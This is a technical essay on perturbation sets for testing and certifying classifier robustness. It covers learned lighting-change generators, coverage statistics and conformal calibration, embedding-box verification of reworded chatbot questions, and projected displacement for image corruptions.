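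The method first uses gradient descent to find latent numbers that reproduce the photograph, comparing both the pixels and a neural network's responses to them. A coverage test needs almost the same search, but with an observed alteration x̃ as the target instead of the original x. A good match to x shows that the set contains something close to the unchanged picture. Gowal and colleagues show pictures of the matches but give no error for them in their main results.

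They report accuracy instead, which rose from 90.2% to 92.3% for a smile detector on photographs of celebrities. A smaller experiment gives indirect evidence about what such a set contains. They trained StyleGAN on coloured digits, 99.9% of them red, and then used its outputs to train a simple linear classifier for digits in red, green and blue. The classifier reached 53.6% accuracy with random colour changes and 85.0% with a search for the worst colour change. The generator could evidently produce useful green and blue digits, but random draws rarely produced them. Mintun and colleagues found that rare examples were enough for a larger network, so whether rare members of the set help seems to depend on the classifier and on how rare they are.

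Gowal and colleagues also search a set that varies, because their program draws five random starting points for each picture and explores a small neighbourhood around each point. Wong and Kolter object that it is hard to know what such a set will capture. A tester could still make pairs by colouring the same digit twice and look for the second version among the program's outputs.

More recent attacks use diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. *TRAIL* (2025) describes one that alters a picture's latent representation so that the result looks natural and fools classifiers the attacker has not seen. As with GANs, a natural-looking result is not evidence of coverage. The attack also updates the diffusion model's weights as it runs. This changes which pictures the model can produce, so a coverage measurement made beforehand would no longer apply.

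*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to define changes in properties such as colour, texture, style and background. Its "stable coverage" is the share of a change's range over which a certificate guarantees the same answer, and does not measure whether observed alterations belong to the set. The researchers checked their changes by eye because there is no standard numerical ground truth. In one example, making a samosa rounder changes the model's answer to gyoza. Perturbed pairs could supply a ground truth for changes of background or colour, since one can photograph the same object twice, but they would be harder to obtain for a rounder version of the same samosa.

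## Changes of lighting in real rooms

A computer program made every perturbed picture in the digit and corruption experiments, but for their last experiment Wong and Kolter used photographs of real rooms in which only the lighting had changed. In *A Dataset of Multi-Illumination Images in the Wild*, Murmann, Gharbi and colleagues (2019) describe photographing 1,016 indoor scenes under 25 lighting conditions each.

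Murmann and colleagues mounted a flash on two motors next to a camera and photographed each scene with the flash aimed in 25 directions. In 18 of them, the flash pointed at a wall or the ceiling, and the bright spot there became the main light source. In the other seven, the beam also fell directly on part or all of the scene. The team switched off the room lights and shut the blinds, which reduced other light to less than 1% of the flash. Nothing in the scene moved during the five minutes of photography, so any two of its pictures form a perturbed pair, which gives 25 × 24 = 600 ordered pairs per scene.

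This is the hardest of Wong and Kolter's tests, for two reasons. Nobody has a simple rule for where the shadows in a real kitchen will fall, because that depends on the shape and material of everything in the room, including things outside the picture. The generator also never has a clean original to start from, so to turn a picture lit from the left into one lit from the right, it has to remove the old shadows and reflections as well as add new ones. With the small corrupted photographs, errors were higher when the generator had to start from an already altered picture.

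The lighting is real but not very varied. *VIDIT* (2020), which presents a rival set of computer-rendered scenes, points out that the rooms are small and controlled and that the light source never changes. Murmann and colleagues also place a grey ball in every scene and adjust each picture so that the ball has the same brightness, which removes much of the change in overall brightness. They acknowledge that their method excludes people, large halls and most outdoor scenes, and that 25 lights are too few to capture very shiny materials.

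The test scenes use the same 25 flash directions as the training scenes. A low error on them is therefore evidence about new scenes under the same kind of light, but little evidence about sunlight or a desk lamp. Murmann and colleagues photographed a few scenes under other lights to test a different network. One scene has a softbox, a diffuse studio lamp, first on the right and then on the left. Pairs like that would make a good extra test of coverage.

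### The encoder at higher resolution

Wong and Kolter built their generator from a U-Net, an image network that passes fine detail directly from its early layers to its late ones, and gave it 256 latent numbers. They trained it on pictures of 125 by 187 pixels for 1,000 passes through the data, then continued for 100 passes at 250 by 375 and 25 passes at 500 by 750. These are the average errors on 30 test scenes:

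| Picture size | Latent radius | Encoder bound | PGD error | Reconstruction error | Expected approximation error | Over-approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 × 187 | 17 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.0040 | 0.049 | 0.13 |
| 250 × 375 | 25 | 0.034 | 0.008 | 0.0042 | 0.049 | 0.27 |
| 500 × 750 | 21 | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.0055 | 0.048 | 0.33 |

(The paper's appendix appears to swap the headings of the last two columns. Its summary table gives 0.049 as the expected error, and the largest error in a set can't be smaller than the average.)

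As the resolution increases, the encoder bound triples while the PGD error rises by half, so the bound goes from about three times the PGD error to almost seven times. With a tolerance of 0.02, a tester who used only the encoder would conclude that the set passes on average at the lowest resolution and fails at the other two, although PGD finds an average error below 0.01 at all three.

At 500 by 750 pixels, the encoder does worse than chance. Its guess has an average error of 0.060, compared with 0.048 for a random member of the set, which is produced by decoding a random latent vector without using x̃.

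The reconstruction error is only 0.0055 at the highest resolution, so the encoder probably still captures the lighting. This error is computed from random draws from the encoder's distribution, while the encoder bound is computed by decoding the distribution's centre. The problem seems to lie with the centre, which the decoder may almost never receive as input during training.

If this is right, the sampling check suggested earlier would give a much better bound, provided that enough draws lie inside the latent ball. At the highest resolution, enough probably do. On the validation scenes, the mean squared distance of the encoder's centres from the prior's centre is about 90. Random spread adds at most 256 if the encoder's distribution is no wider than the prior's. The total of 346 corresponds to a distance of 18.6, which is less than the ball's radius of 21. At the lowest resolution, the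 same calculation gives 17.8, slightly more than the radius of 17, so many draws could fall outside.

The 50-step search starts from the encoder's guess and may no longer reach a good minimum as that guess gets worse, so the search could account for part of the rise in PGD error from 0.006 to 0.009. Because the PGD errors are upper bounds, they can't establish Wong and Kolter's conclusion that quality gets slightly worse at higher resolution, though it may be true. The over-approximation error is a lower bound, so its rise from 0.13 to 0.33 shows that the larger sets contain pictures much further from x̃.

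### What an error of 0.006 means here

Wong and Kolter don't report the unchanged-input error, which for this data is the distance between two photographs of one scene under different lights. The expected approximation error of 0.049 gives a rough estimate of it. If random members of the set look like real changes of lighting, two real photographs should also be about 0.049 apart, and the PGD error of 0.006 would be about an eighth of that distance.

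Mean squared error also gives little weight to small, bright details. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a metal kettle has a reflection of 11 by 11 pixels that is 0.8 brighter than the metal around it. In a picture of 125 by 187 pixels, leaving out the reflection adds only 0.0033 to the error. A learned set could miss the reflection and still have a member within 0.006 of x̃. Murmann and colleagues describe such reflections as a significant challenge for many relighting programs, so a tester should check them separately.

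### Labelling materials

The data set labels each pixel's material, such as wood, fabric or metal, using labels that Murmann and colleagues collected from crowd workers. Wong and Kolter trained networks to predict these labels and tested them on real photographs under varying light. They also attacked each network by searching the learned set for the worst lighting, within radii that contain 50%, 75% and 100% of the validation encodings. They report the percentage of correct predictions.

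| Training | Real photographs | Attack, radius 7.35 | Attack, radius 8.81 | Attack, radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed light | 37.2 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 14.9 |
| All the real photographs | 45.2 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 27.1 |
| Random members of the learned set | 41.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 24.7 |
| Worst members of the learned set | 41.7 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.4 |

Under attack at the full radius, training on the worst members of the learned set gives 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for training directly on the photographs. But the attack searches the same set that the first network trained on, and on real photographs direct training is ahead by 3.5 points. On the real test corruptions, by contrast, training on the learned set gave higher accuracy than direct training.

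One possible reason is that 25 photographs per scene already provide plenty of variety, whereas the direct training on corruptions used only the highest severity. The generator can then add less, and its errors may do some harm.

The 8.3-point gain under attack matters only if the worst members of the perturbation set are realistic. Wong and Kolter note that at radius 17 the attack begins to cast dark shadows over parts of the picture to make the network fail. If a shadow completely hides an object, nobody can tell what the object is made of, so some of the mistakes at this radius may be unavoidable. A perturbation set with low approximation error can still contain such pictures.

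### From thirty scenes to other rooms

An average error of 0.006 describes 30 particular scenes, but someone who wants to use the set elsewhere needs to know how often it will fail in a new scene.

The average can again hide failures. An average error of 0.006 could mean that all 30 scenes have an error of 0.006, or that 27 have 0.002 and three have 0.042. In the second case, the set nearly fails on a tenth of the scenes, since an error of 0.042 is not much better than a random member's.

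A quantile is more informative. The 90% quantile is the error that 90% of the scenes do not exceed, which is 0.006 in the first case and 0.002 in the second. It looks better in the second case because the three bad scenes do not affect it, so one should report several quantiles. The maximum, 0.042, does reveal them, but it tends to grow as one tests more scenes, and a single faulty photograph can determine it.

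The simplest summary of coverage is the share of scenes that pass, where a scene passes if all 600 of its pairs have an error below the tester's chosen δ. If the true pass rate is p, the chance that n independently chosen scenes all pass is pⁿ. For 30 scenes, this chance is 5% when p is 0.905, so if all 30 pass, the 95% lower confidence bound on the pass rate is 90.5%. If one fails, the bound drops to 85.1%. To reach a bound of 99% without any failures, the tester needs 299 scenes, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

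The same bound applies if the tester sets δ afterwards to the largest error in the 30 scenes. With 95% confidence, at least 90.5% of new scenes will then have an error no larger than δ. Wong and Kolter use a bound of this type to certify classifiers from random samples, but not for coverage. They report only average errors, so readers can't tell how many of the 30 scenes would pass at a given δ.

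Ordered pairs of pictures from the same scene are not independent, so the lower bound should be based on the number of scenes. If the generator can't handle a mirror on the wall, for example, it will probably fail on most pictures of that room. Thirty scenes have 18,000 ordered pairs, and if all of them passed, treating them as independent would give a lower bound of 99.98%, which is too high.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters for an average pass rate. If a tester checks m pairs in each of N scenes, and the results within a scene have correlation ρ, they are worth about

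Nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent pairs. With 25 pairs from each of 30 scenes and a correlation of 0.5, the 750 results are worth about 58. With a correlation of 1 they are worth 30.

Even the scenes may not be independent. Murmann and colleagues photographed an average of about eleven scenes per room, in 95 rooms across 12 buildings. Two scenes in the same kitchen share walls, and those walls reflect the flash. Neither paper describes a split that keeps rooms apart, so some test scenes may come from rooms that the generator saw in training. For a claim about new buildings, the sample size is the number of buildings. Even if every scene in all 12 buildings passed, and none of them had been used in training, the lower bound on the share of buildings where every scene passes would be only 77.9%.

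### Calibrating the latent radius

The same issue applies to the latent radius, because Wong and Kolter set it to the greatest encoding distance on validation data. For the lighting set, that data came from 25 scenes.

Each scene's score is the greatest encoding distance among its pairs. If the 25 validation scenes and one new scene are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to be drawn in any order, then the new scene's score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 26. The chance that it is the highest, and so exceeds the radius, is at most 1/26, or 3.8%.

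This figure is an average over all possible validation sets, and the radius from any particular set may be large enough for a smaller share of new scenes. The argument used for the test scenes gives 95% confidence only that the radius is large enough for at least 88.7% of new scenes.

Neither figure applies to the published set, because the validation scenes were a different kind from the test scenes. Wong and Kolter used the 30 test scenes supplied with the data but chose 25 "drylab" scenes for validation, and they don't explain the term. MIT CSAIL's *Multi Illumination Supplementary Material* lists 163 kitchens, 152 living rooms, 101 "staged" scenes and 65 "lab" scenes, but no "drylab" scenes. If "drylab" means a laboratory, a radius chosen there may be too small or too large for a kitchen. Counting the test scenes with an encoding beyond 17 would give some indication of whether it is.

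Taking a high-ranking score from held-out data is the basis of conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing the size of a set so that it contains a new outcome with a stated probability. Researchers in that field call this probability "coverage", but the word has a different meaning here. For a probability of 1 − α, one sorts the n held-out scores in ascending order and takes the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 25 scenes, this is the 24th smallest score for 90% and the largest for 95%. A probability of 99% requires at least 99 scenes.

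Recent work applies this to robust optimisation, where a planner looks for the decision with the best worst-case result over an "uncertainty set" of possible outcomes. These sets contain quantities such as forecast errors instead of pictures, but they play a similar role to S(x). *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) collects scores on calibration data after a black-box model has made its forecasts. It allows almost any score, even one that is not a true distance, provided the researcher fixes it before calibration.

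That freedom helps with perturbation sets because encoding distance is the wrong score for coverage. An encoding inside the ball can still decode to a picture far from x̃. A better score for a pair comes from a fixed search for latent vectors whose outputs are within δ of x̃. The score is the length of the shortest vector found, measured from the prior's centre in the prior's units, or infinity if the search finds none. A scene's score is the highest among its pairs, and the radius is the scene score at the conformal rank. With 99 calibration scenes and α = 0.1, for example, the radius is the 90th smallest score. With probability at least 90%, the perturbation set then has a member within δ of x̃ for every pair in a new exchangeable scene.

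This guarantee holds even if the search is poor, because any latent vector it returns inside the radius proves that the set covers the pair. A poor search returns longer vectors than necessary, which makes the radius too large, so the set contains more unrealistic pictures.

If more than a tenth of the calibration scenes have an infinite score, no finite radius is large enough, and the generator has to improve, because a larger latent ball can't add a kind of shadow that the decoder is unable to produce. *Which Directions Matter?* (2026) similarly argues that calibrating an uncertainty set's radius gives a guarantee but typically doesn't settle which directions of variation the set should include.

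The calibration scenes also have to be separate from the training scenes, because a generator usually does better on scenes it has trained on. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) learns the shape of an uncertainty set from one part of the data and then recalibrates it on independent data. Its sets have flat sides, which according to the paper may suit highly nonlinear uncertainty less well, and it leaves sets built from neural networks to future work. A learned set of lighting changes is of that more complicated kind, but the ranking argument doesn't depend on the set's shape, so it still holds for a trained generator.

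There are enough photographs to try this. *Latent Intrinsics Emerge from Training to Relight* (2024), which trains another relighting network on the same data, reports 1,015 scenes and uses the official split, which assigns 985 to training. Setting aside 99 scenes for calibration and 299 for testing would leave 617 to train the generator. A claim about new rooms would require keeping all the scenes from each room in the same part of the split, and the 95 rooms would then be too few for a 99% guarantee.

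## Reworded sentences and the regions drawn around them

Sentences change in discrete steps, unlike photographs, which can be darkened by any amount, however small. "Are you a robot?" can become "Are you a robt?" or "Is this a machine?", but no sentence lies halfway between them. Verifiers work on continuous regions, so they can't take a set of sentences as input.

Researchers get around this with a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector called its embedding. A second, smaller network classifies the embedding, and the verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout a region around the embedding of x. S(x) is then the set of sentences whose embeddings lie in that region. Researchers can't list these sentences, because there is no general way to turn a vector back into a sentence, and most vectors in the region don't correspond to any sentence.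 They can still check whether S(x) contains a particular rewording by encoding it and checking whether the coordinates of its embedding fall within the region.

In *NLP Verification* (2024, published in the *European Journal of Applied Mathematics* in 2025), Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues ran this check on a large scale. They used two collections containing questions that a chatbot should recognise reliably. One has 6,800 questions, half of which ask in some way whether the user is talking to a robot. The other has 2,917, of which 1,417 are medical. The classifier has to pick out the robot questions in the first and the medical ones in the second. It is small enough to verify, with embeddings of 30 numbers as input and one hidden layer of 128 units. The proof does not cover the sentence encoder, a version of Sentence-BERT with 22 million parameters.

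### Cubes and boxes

The simplest region is the ε-cube, the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x's embedding. Its shape does not depend on language. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) warns that such a region may contain no valid sentence other than x.

The alternative is to let actual rewordings determine the shape. ("Rewording" includes typing errors here.) Casadio and colleagues generate rewordings s₁, …, s_b of x, encode them together with x, and take the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. The region is the box between these limits:

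{v : minᵢ E(sᵢ)ⱼ ≤ vⱼ ≤ maxᵢ E(sᵢ)ⱼ for every coordinate j}

Here E is the sentence encoder and s₀ is x itself. They call this box a semantic subspace, or a hyper-rectangle. Before drawing it, they rotate the coordinates to line up with the directions in which the embeddings vary most, which makes the box tighter.

The rewordings come from three sources. One program makes typing errors by inserting, deleting, repeating or swapping characters, or by replacing a character with its neighbour on the keyboard. Another edits words by deleting, repeating or reordering them, adding a negation, or changing the number or tense of a verb. Language models reword whole sentences. The first experiments used Polyjuice, a model trained on pairs of related sentences, and later ones used the chatbot Vicuna.

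### A two-dimensional example

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates. The original question is at (0, 0), and three rewordings are at (0.3, −0.1), (0.6, 0.1) and (0.8, 0). The box around all four runs from 0 to 0.8 in the first coordinate and from −0.1 to 0.1 in the second, so its area is 0.16. A square of the same area centred on the original has sides of 0.4, so ε = 0.2.

A fourth rewording at (0.5, 0.05) is inside the box but outside the square, because its first coordinate differs from the original's by 0.5. Half of the square lies to the left of the original, where there are no rewordings, and the square doesn't reach far enough to the right. The box's weakness is that the original lies on its edge, so a rewording at (−0.05, 0) would be inside the square but outside the box.

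A rewording at (0.81, 0) misses the box by 0.01 and one at (3, 3) misses it by more than 3, but a membership test counts both simply as outside. The approximation error would be much larger for the second, and it is as easy to calculate for a box as for an ℓ∞ ball. Casadio and colleagues report only the share of rewordings inside the box, which amounts to a coverage test with no tolerance. This suits certification, because a proof about the box doesn't apply to a vector just outside it.

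### Counting the rewordings inside

Their count has four steps:

1. Draw a region around each robot question, or each medical question, in the training data.
2. Run the editing programs on the same questions again, applying each kind of edit four times at random places. This produced 144,500 reworded robot questions and 11,209 medical ones.
3. Encode every rewording.
4. Count a rewording as contained if at least one region holds its embedding.

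The last step is more lenient than the necessary subset property because it counts a misspelt question even if the question lies only in the region around a different question. This doesn't harm the classifier, which should give the same answer in all these regions. However, the share of rewordings that lie in the region around their own original is at most the share counted here.

The table shows the results for the classifier without robust training. The robot boxes come from word edits and the medical ones from Polyjuice. The last row is for a single box around the whole class, which Casadio and colleagues shrank until it contained no known sentence from the other class. The verifier is ERAN, which is fast but may fail to find a proof that exists.

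| Region | Robot rewordings contained | Robot regions verified | Medical rewordings contained | Medical regions verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 2.0% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 97.9% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 38.5% | 0.0% | 28.5% | 5.0% |
| Box around rewordings | 47.7% | 1.8% | 28.7% | 50.1% |
| One box around the class | 50.9% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.0% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify and nearly useless. Of the 11,209 medical rewordings, they contain ten.

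For the robot questions, the percentage of rewordings inside the boxes is nine points higher than inside cubes of similar volume. For the medical questions, the boxes contain only 28 more rewordings, although the average box has 200 times the volume of the cube. (In 30 dimensions, making the sides 19% longer is enough to multiply the volume by 200.) Verification is therefore a stronger reason to use boxes than containment.

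The 47.7% does not cover whole-sentence paraphrases, because the test rewordings of the robot questions are all typing errors and word edits. It may also include duplicates of sentences used to draw the boxes. As the paper describes them, three of the eleven kinds of edit (negation, verb number and verb tense) involve no random choice, so repeating one would produce the same sentence that helped to draw the box, and that sentence is automatically inside the box. Casadio and colleagues do not mention removing duplicates. If each kind of edit is equally common, these three could account for up to 27 of the 47.7 percentage points.

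A simple calculation suggests that new rewordings should seldom fall inside such a box. Each robot box surrounds seven embeddings, the original and six word edits. If a new rewording comes from the same process as those seven, its value in any one coordinate has a 2 in 8 chance of being the smallest or largest of the eight, which would put it outside the box. If the 30 coordinates were independent, the chance of being inside in all of them would be 0.75³⁰, or about 1 in 5,600. Under the same assumptions, each box would need to surround about 87 embeddings to contain half of the new rewordings.

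The true share should be higher than this calculation gives, because real coordinates are not independent and a rewording can land in another question's box. But the calculation shows why a handful of rewordings is a weak basis for a box with many dimensions. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) drew boxes around 9,900 toxic prompts. The boxes contained 83% of new toxic prompts for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama-3.1-8B, whose embeddings have many more coordinates.

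### Containing more and proving less

If one region lies inside another, the larger one contains at least as many rewordings, and any proof about the larger one also holds for the smaller. Enlarging a region can therefore only raise the first percentage in the table and lower the second, which is the norm-ball dilemma applied to text.

Changing the shape can improve both, because a cube and a box of similar volume don't contain each other. Marabou, a slower verifier that is exact in principle, verified 11.7% of the robot boxes and 1.8% of the cubes with ε = 0.05. For the medical questions, it verified 61.6% of the boxes and 38.0% of the cubes.

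Adversarial training helps much more. When Casadio and colleagues trained classifiers on the worst vectors that PGD could find inside the boxes, Marabou verified 45.1% of the robot boxes and 82.2% of the medical ones. Adding the reworded sentences to the training data as ordinary examples did not have this effect, and it made verification much harder for the medical questions. Marabou verified only 38.2% of the medical Polyjuice boxes when the classifier had been trained on Polyjuice rewordings.

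An unverified region does not show that the classifier fails on any sentence. The vector that breaks the proof may not correspond to a sentence, or the verifier may have stopped early. Another verifier, αβ-CROWN, proved 88.4% of the same medical boxes for the same trained classifier, so at least six percentage points of the boxes that Marabou failed to prove contained no counterexample.

For a user, the most relevant number is the share of new rewordings that fall inside verified regions. Casadio and colleagues report such a share in their final experiment, which drew boxes from typing errors, word edits and Vicuna's rewordings together. Their best classifiers reach 21.7% for the robot questions and 70.6% for the medical ones. However, these percentages are out of 44,013 and 15,530 rewordings, exactly the numbers generated to draw the boxes. Those rewordings are apparently the ones counted,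 and each lies in its own box by construction. The share inside verified boxes must then be close to the share of boxes verified, which is 21.9% for the robot questions and 73.5% for the medical ones.

### Sentences that don't belong

A verified region can contain a sentence with the wrong meaning for two reasons. The sentence encoder may place an unrelated sentence inside the region, or the program that generated the rewordings may have produced one that differs in meaning from the original.

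To check verified boxes for unrelated sentences, Casadio and colleagues encoded rewordings of questions from the other class and tested whether any fell inside. They call the share of boxes containing at least one such rewording the embedding error. None of the 12,709 non-medical rewordings fell inside a verified medical box. For the robot questions, the worst result was three boxes out of 3,400, or 0.09%, with 101 rewordings from the other class inside them. The 3,400 boxes include unverified ones. Among verified boxes alone, the error is about 0.4%, which is still low.

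One of the intruders was "You a chump", a rewording of "Are you a chump?". Replacing "chump" with "robot" would turn it into a robot question with a missing word. Some intruders may also result from doubtful labels. The original data assigns the scrambled question "are robot you you a" to the other class, although a word edit of a robot question could easily produce something like it.

For the second problem, two people judged 290 pairs of original and reworded sentences. Each decided whether the reworded sentence still deserved its label:

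| Rewordings | First judge: label wrong | First judge: unsure | Second judge: label wrong | Second judge: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, typing and word edits | 0.9% | 10.9% | 4.5% | 10.0% |
| Robot, Vicuna | 20.0% | 2.0% | 24.0% | 6.0% |
| Medical, typing and word edits | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Medical, Vicuna | 4.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 26.0% |

The two judges often disagreed about which sentences had the wrong label. Their agreement score was 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. But both found that Vicuna changed the label of at least a fifth of the robot questions they saw. For example, a question about whether "you" are a computer or a human became a question about whether "it" is a machine or a person, so it was no longer about the chatbot.

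The embedding error excludes these sentences because it covers only rewordings of questions that began in the other class. If Vicuna turns a robot question into something else, the new sentence is still used to draw the box, so it is always inside it. Vicuna produced about four rewordings of each robot question. If a fifth of them have the wrong label, independently of each other, about 59% of the boxes contain at least one before any filtering. The errors probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower this figure, but it would remain far above 0.09%.

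Casadio and colleagues tried to remove bad rewordings by discarding any whose embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less with the original's, which means an angle of at least 53 degrees between the two embeddings. With Sentence-BERT, 67.0% of Vicuna's robot rewordings passed this filter, along with 87.8% of the typing errors and 99.2% of the word edits, which include negations. Only 131 of the 17,340 word edits failed, so if a sixth of all the word edits were negations, at least 95% of the negations passed.

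Adding "not" to a robot question usually leaves it a robot question, so the filter did little harm here. Negation matters more in the medical data, where Casadio and colleagues excluded it from the edits because "pain when straightening knee" and "no pain when straightening knee" might need different labels. The filter also raised the share of robot boxes verified from 15.9% to 21.9%.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a more direct check of the sentence encoder. The tester lists some edits that preserve the meaning of x, such as synonyms, and some that change it, such as negations or different quantities. The "selective gap" is

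(distance to the nearest meaning-changing edit)² − (distance to the farthest meaning-preserving edit)².

If the gap is positive, some ℓ2 ball around x's embedding contains all the listed harmless edits and none of the listed harmful ones. If the farthest harmless edit is 0.5 away and the nearest harmful one is 0.3 away, the gap is 0.3² − 0.5² = −0.16, and any ball large enough to contain the first edit also contains the second. A box might still separate them if they lie in different directions. The gap is computed only from the listed edits, so even when it is positive, the ball may contain an unlisted harmful paraphrase or exclude an unlisted harmless one.

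### Paraphrases further from the original

Typing errors and word edits keep most of a sentence intact, while a real paraphrase may share few words with it. Recent measurements suggest that a paraphrase's embedding is also much further from the original's. *LAG-XAI* (2026) reports an average angle of 44 degrees between the embeddings of true paraphrases, which puts vectors of length 1 about 0.75 apart. A cube with ε = 0.05 in 30 dimensions extends at most 0.05 × √30, or about 0.27, from its centre. The average paraphrase would therefore fall outside the cube unless shortening the embeddings to 30 numbers removed nearly two-thirds of the distance. This comparison is rough because the angle and the cube come from papers that use different sentence encoders.

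The cosine filter's limit of 53 degrees is only nine degrees above the average of these angles, so the filter probably discards some true paraphrases as well as false ones. If so, the boxes are easier to verify partly because they leave out harder rewordings.

Sentence encoders may separate paraphrases because they rely too much on exact wording. *PTEB* (2025) tested this by having language models paraphrase the sentences in 20 standard data sets. The encoders' average score fell on 18 of them. People rated how similar the paraphrases were in meaning to the originals, which makes it less likely that bad paraphrases caused the whole drop.

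The shape of the region matters too. Bedratyuk (2026), in *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space*, generated over 300,000 sentences from templates with interchangeable words and examined how the embeddings of similar sentences cluster. Curved surfaces fitted the clusters better than flat ones. A box around a curved cluster contains a lot of empty space, which makes the box harder to verify without covering any more sentences. But template sentences are more regular than the paraphrases people write, so this is indirect evidence about human paraphrases. Bedratyuk also found that artificial embeddings that fit the surface well did not necessarily improve a classifier trained on them.

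Some researchers perturb a language model's hidden states, the vectors it computes from its input. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) describes training a model against learned perturbations of this kind to make it robust to paraphrased questions without searching for the worst paraphrase. To test whether the permitted perturbations cover a human paraphrase, one could run the model on the original question and the paraphrase, subtract the hidden states, and check whether the permitted set includes the difference.

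*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) relates such regions to attacks with real text. Its theory lets an attacker choose any point in an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) around the original embedding, whereas practical attacks try a finite list of candidate paraphrases. If a paraphrase on the list changes the classifier's answer, that is a real failure regardless of how the region is drawn. If none does, the classifier could still fail on a paraphrase that isn't on the list.

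## A set that leaves out changes of class

Projected displacement, which Muthukumar and colleagues proposed as a replacement for norms, measures how far a change moves a picture towards other classes. Heavy noise can therefore get a low value, and S(x) can include large harmless corruptions without a trained generator. (The version presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025 has the title *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*.)

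### Progress towards the boundary

Write the change as δ = x̃ − x. A direction u is a vector of length 1, and it is unsafe at x if moving the picture along it eventually produces a picture of another class. Let g(x, u) be the distance from x to the class boundary in that direction. The projection ⟨δ, u⟩, which is the sum of the products of matching values in δ and u, gives the distance that δ moves the picture along u. Then

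projected displacement = max over unsafe u of max(0, ⟨δ, u⟩) / g(x, u).

A negative projection counts as zero because the change moves the picture away from that boundary. Dividing by g turns each projection into a fraction of the distance to the boundary. The maximum is there because crossing the boundary in one direction is enough to change the class.

If x̃ belongs to a different class from x, the direction from x to x̃ is unsafe and the boundary is no further from x than x̃ is, so the change's value is at least 1. The set of changes with values below 1 therefore contains no change of class, as Muthukumar and colleagues prove.

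The theorem guarantees that the set leaves out changes of class, but the set can also leave out harmless changes. Suppose the class of a two-pixel picture depends only on whether the right-hand pixel is above 0.7, and x = (0.5, 0.5). Raising the left-hand pixel to 1 can't change the class. But it also moves the picture 0.354 along the diagonal on which both pixels get brighter, and the boundary is only 0.283 away in that direction. The projected displacement is therefore 0.354/0.283 = 1.25, so a threshold of 1 excludes the change.

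### Training pictures in place of the boundary

Nobody knows where the boundary between pictures of lionfish and pictures of fire engines lies. But if w is a training picture of a different class from x, the direction from x to w is unsafe, because the boundary must lie somewhere between them. Muthukumar and colleagues assume that it lies halfway. For ImageNet, they store 50 pictures from each of the 1,000 classes, which gives 999 × 50 = 49,950 unsafe directions for each x.

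At a threshold of 1, a change belongs to the set if its projection towards every stored w is at most half the distance from x to w. Equivalently, though the paper does not mention this, the changed picture must be at least as close to x, in ℓ2 distance, as to any stored picture of another class.

In two dimensions, let x = (0.5, 0.5) and let the stored pictures be A = (0.5, 0.9) and B = (0.9, 0.2), at distances of 0.4 and 0.5. These four changes all have an ℓ2 norm of 0.3:

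| Change | Towards A | Towards B | Projected displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right pixel brighter | 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Left pixel brighter | 0 | 0.24 / 0.25 = 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Right pixel darker | 0 | 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Left pixel darker | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first change falls outside the set. It produces (0.5, 0.8), which is 0.3 from x and 0.1 from A.

Each stored picture excludes every change on the far side of a flat boundary. The remaining set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside it. Multiplying δ by any number multiplies its projected displacement by the same number, so dividing an excluded change by its value brings it to the edge of the set.

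A coverage test therefore takes one evaluation of a function at x̃ − x, with no encoder and no latent search. If the pair fails, the same calculation gives upper and lower bounds on the approximation error. The scaled-back change is in the set, so the ℓ2 error is at most ‖δ‖(1 − 1/v), where v is the projected displacement. The error is at least the largest amount by which δ oversteps any one of the flat boundaries. For the brighter right pixel, both bounds are 0.1. With a learned set, a comparable lower bound would require ruling out every latent vector.

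The paper also offers a slower projection, which repeatedly moves the change onto the boundary it oversteps most. Muthukumar and colleagues call this projection exact, but such a procedure generally converges to a member of a convex set that may not be the closest one, so the distance it gives is another upper bound.

### Separating corruptions from class changes

In the rose-hip example, harmless noise and a change of class had the same ℓ∞ norm. Projection separates them because random ups and downs largely cancel in the sum. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 has an ℓ2 norm of about 116. Yet its projection onto any one direction is typically about 0.3, and the largest of 49,950 projections should be only about 1.3. Real noise corruptions have larger projections than this, probably because clipping to the range from 0 to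 1 raises dark values and lowers bright ones, which moves the picture towards grey.

In their ImageNet experiment with 30 corruptions, Muthukumar and colleagues also averaged projected displacement and DreamSim. They used the differences between pairs of validation pictures with different labels as class changes. They set the threshold for each measure at roughly half its average value for these class changes: 1 for projected displacement, 0.5 for the ℓ∞ norm and 0.25 for DreamSim.

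At the lowest severity, almost all corruptions were below the thresholds, although some blur, noise and occlusion exceeded 0.5 in ℓ∞. Blur and Gaussian noise stayed below 1 in projected displacement even at high severity, but severe weather and digital corruptions exceeded 1. For both projected displacement and DreamSim, a threshold could be set that excluded the class changes and included most corruptions. Both measures mostly rose with severity.

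The paper's appendix lists values for the lionfish photograph under 49 corruptions, along with one class change. Applying the same thresholds, and giving the ℓ2 norm a threshold of half its value for the class change, produces this count:

| Measure | Corruptions inside, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Projected displacement | 41 |
| ℓ2 norm | 37 |
| DreamSim | 33 |
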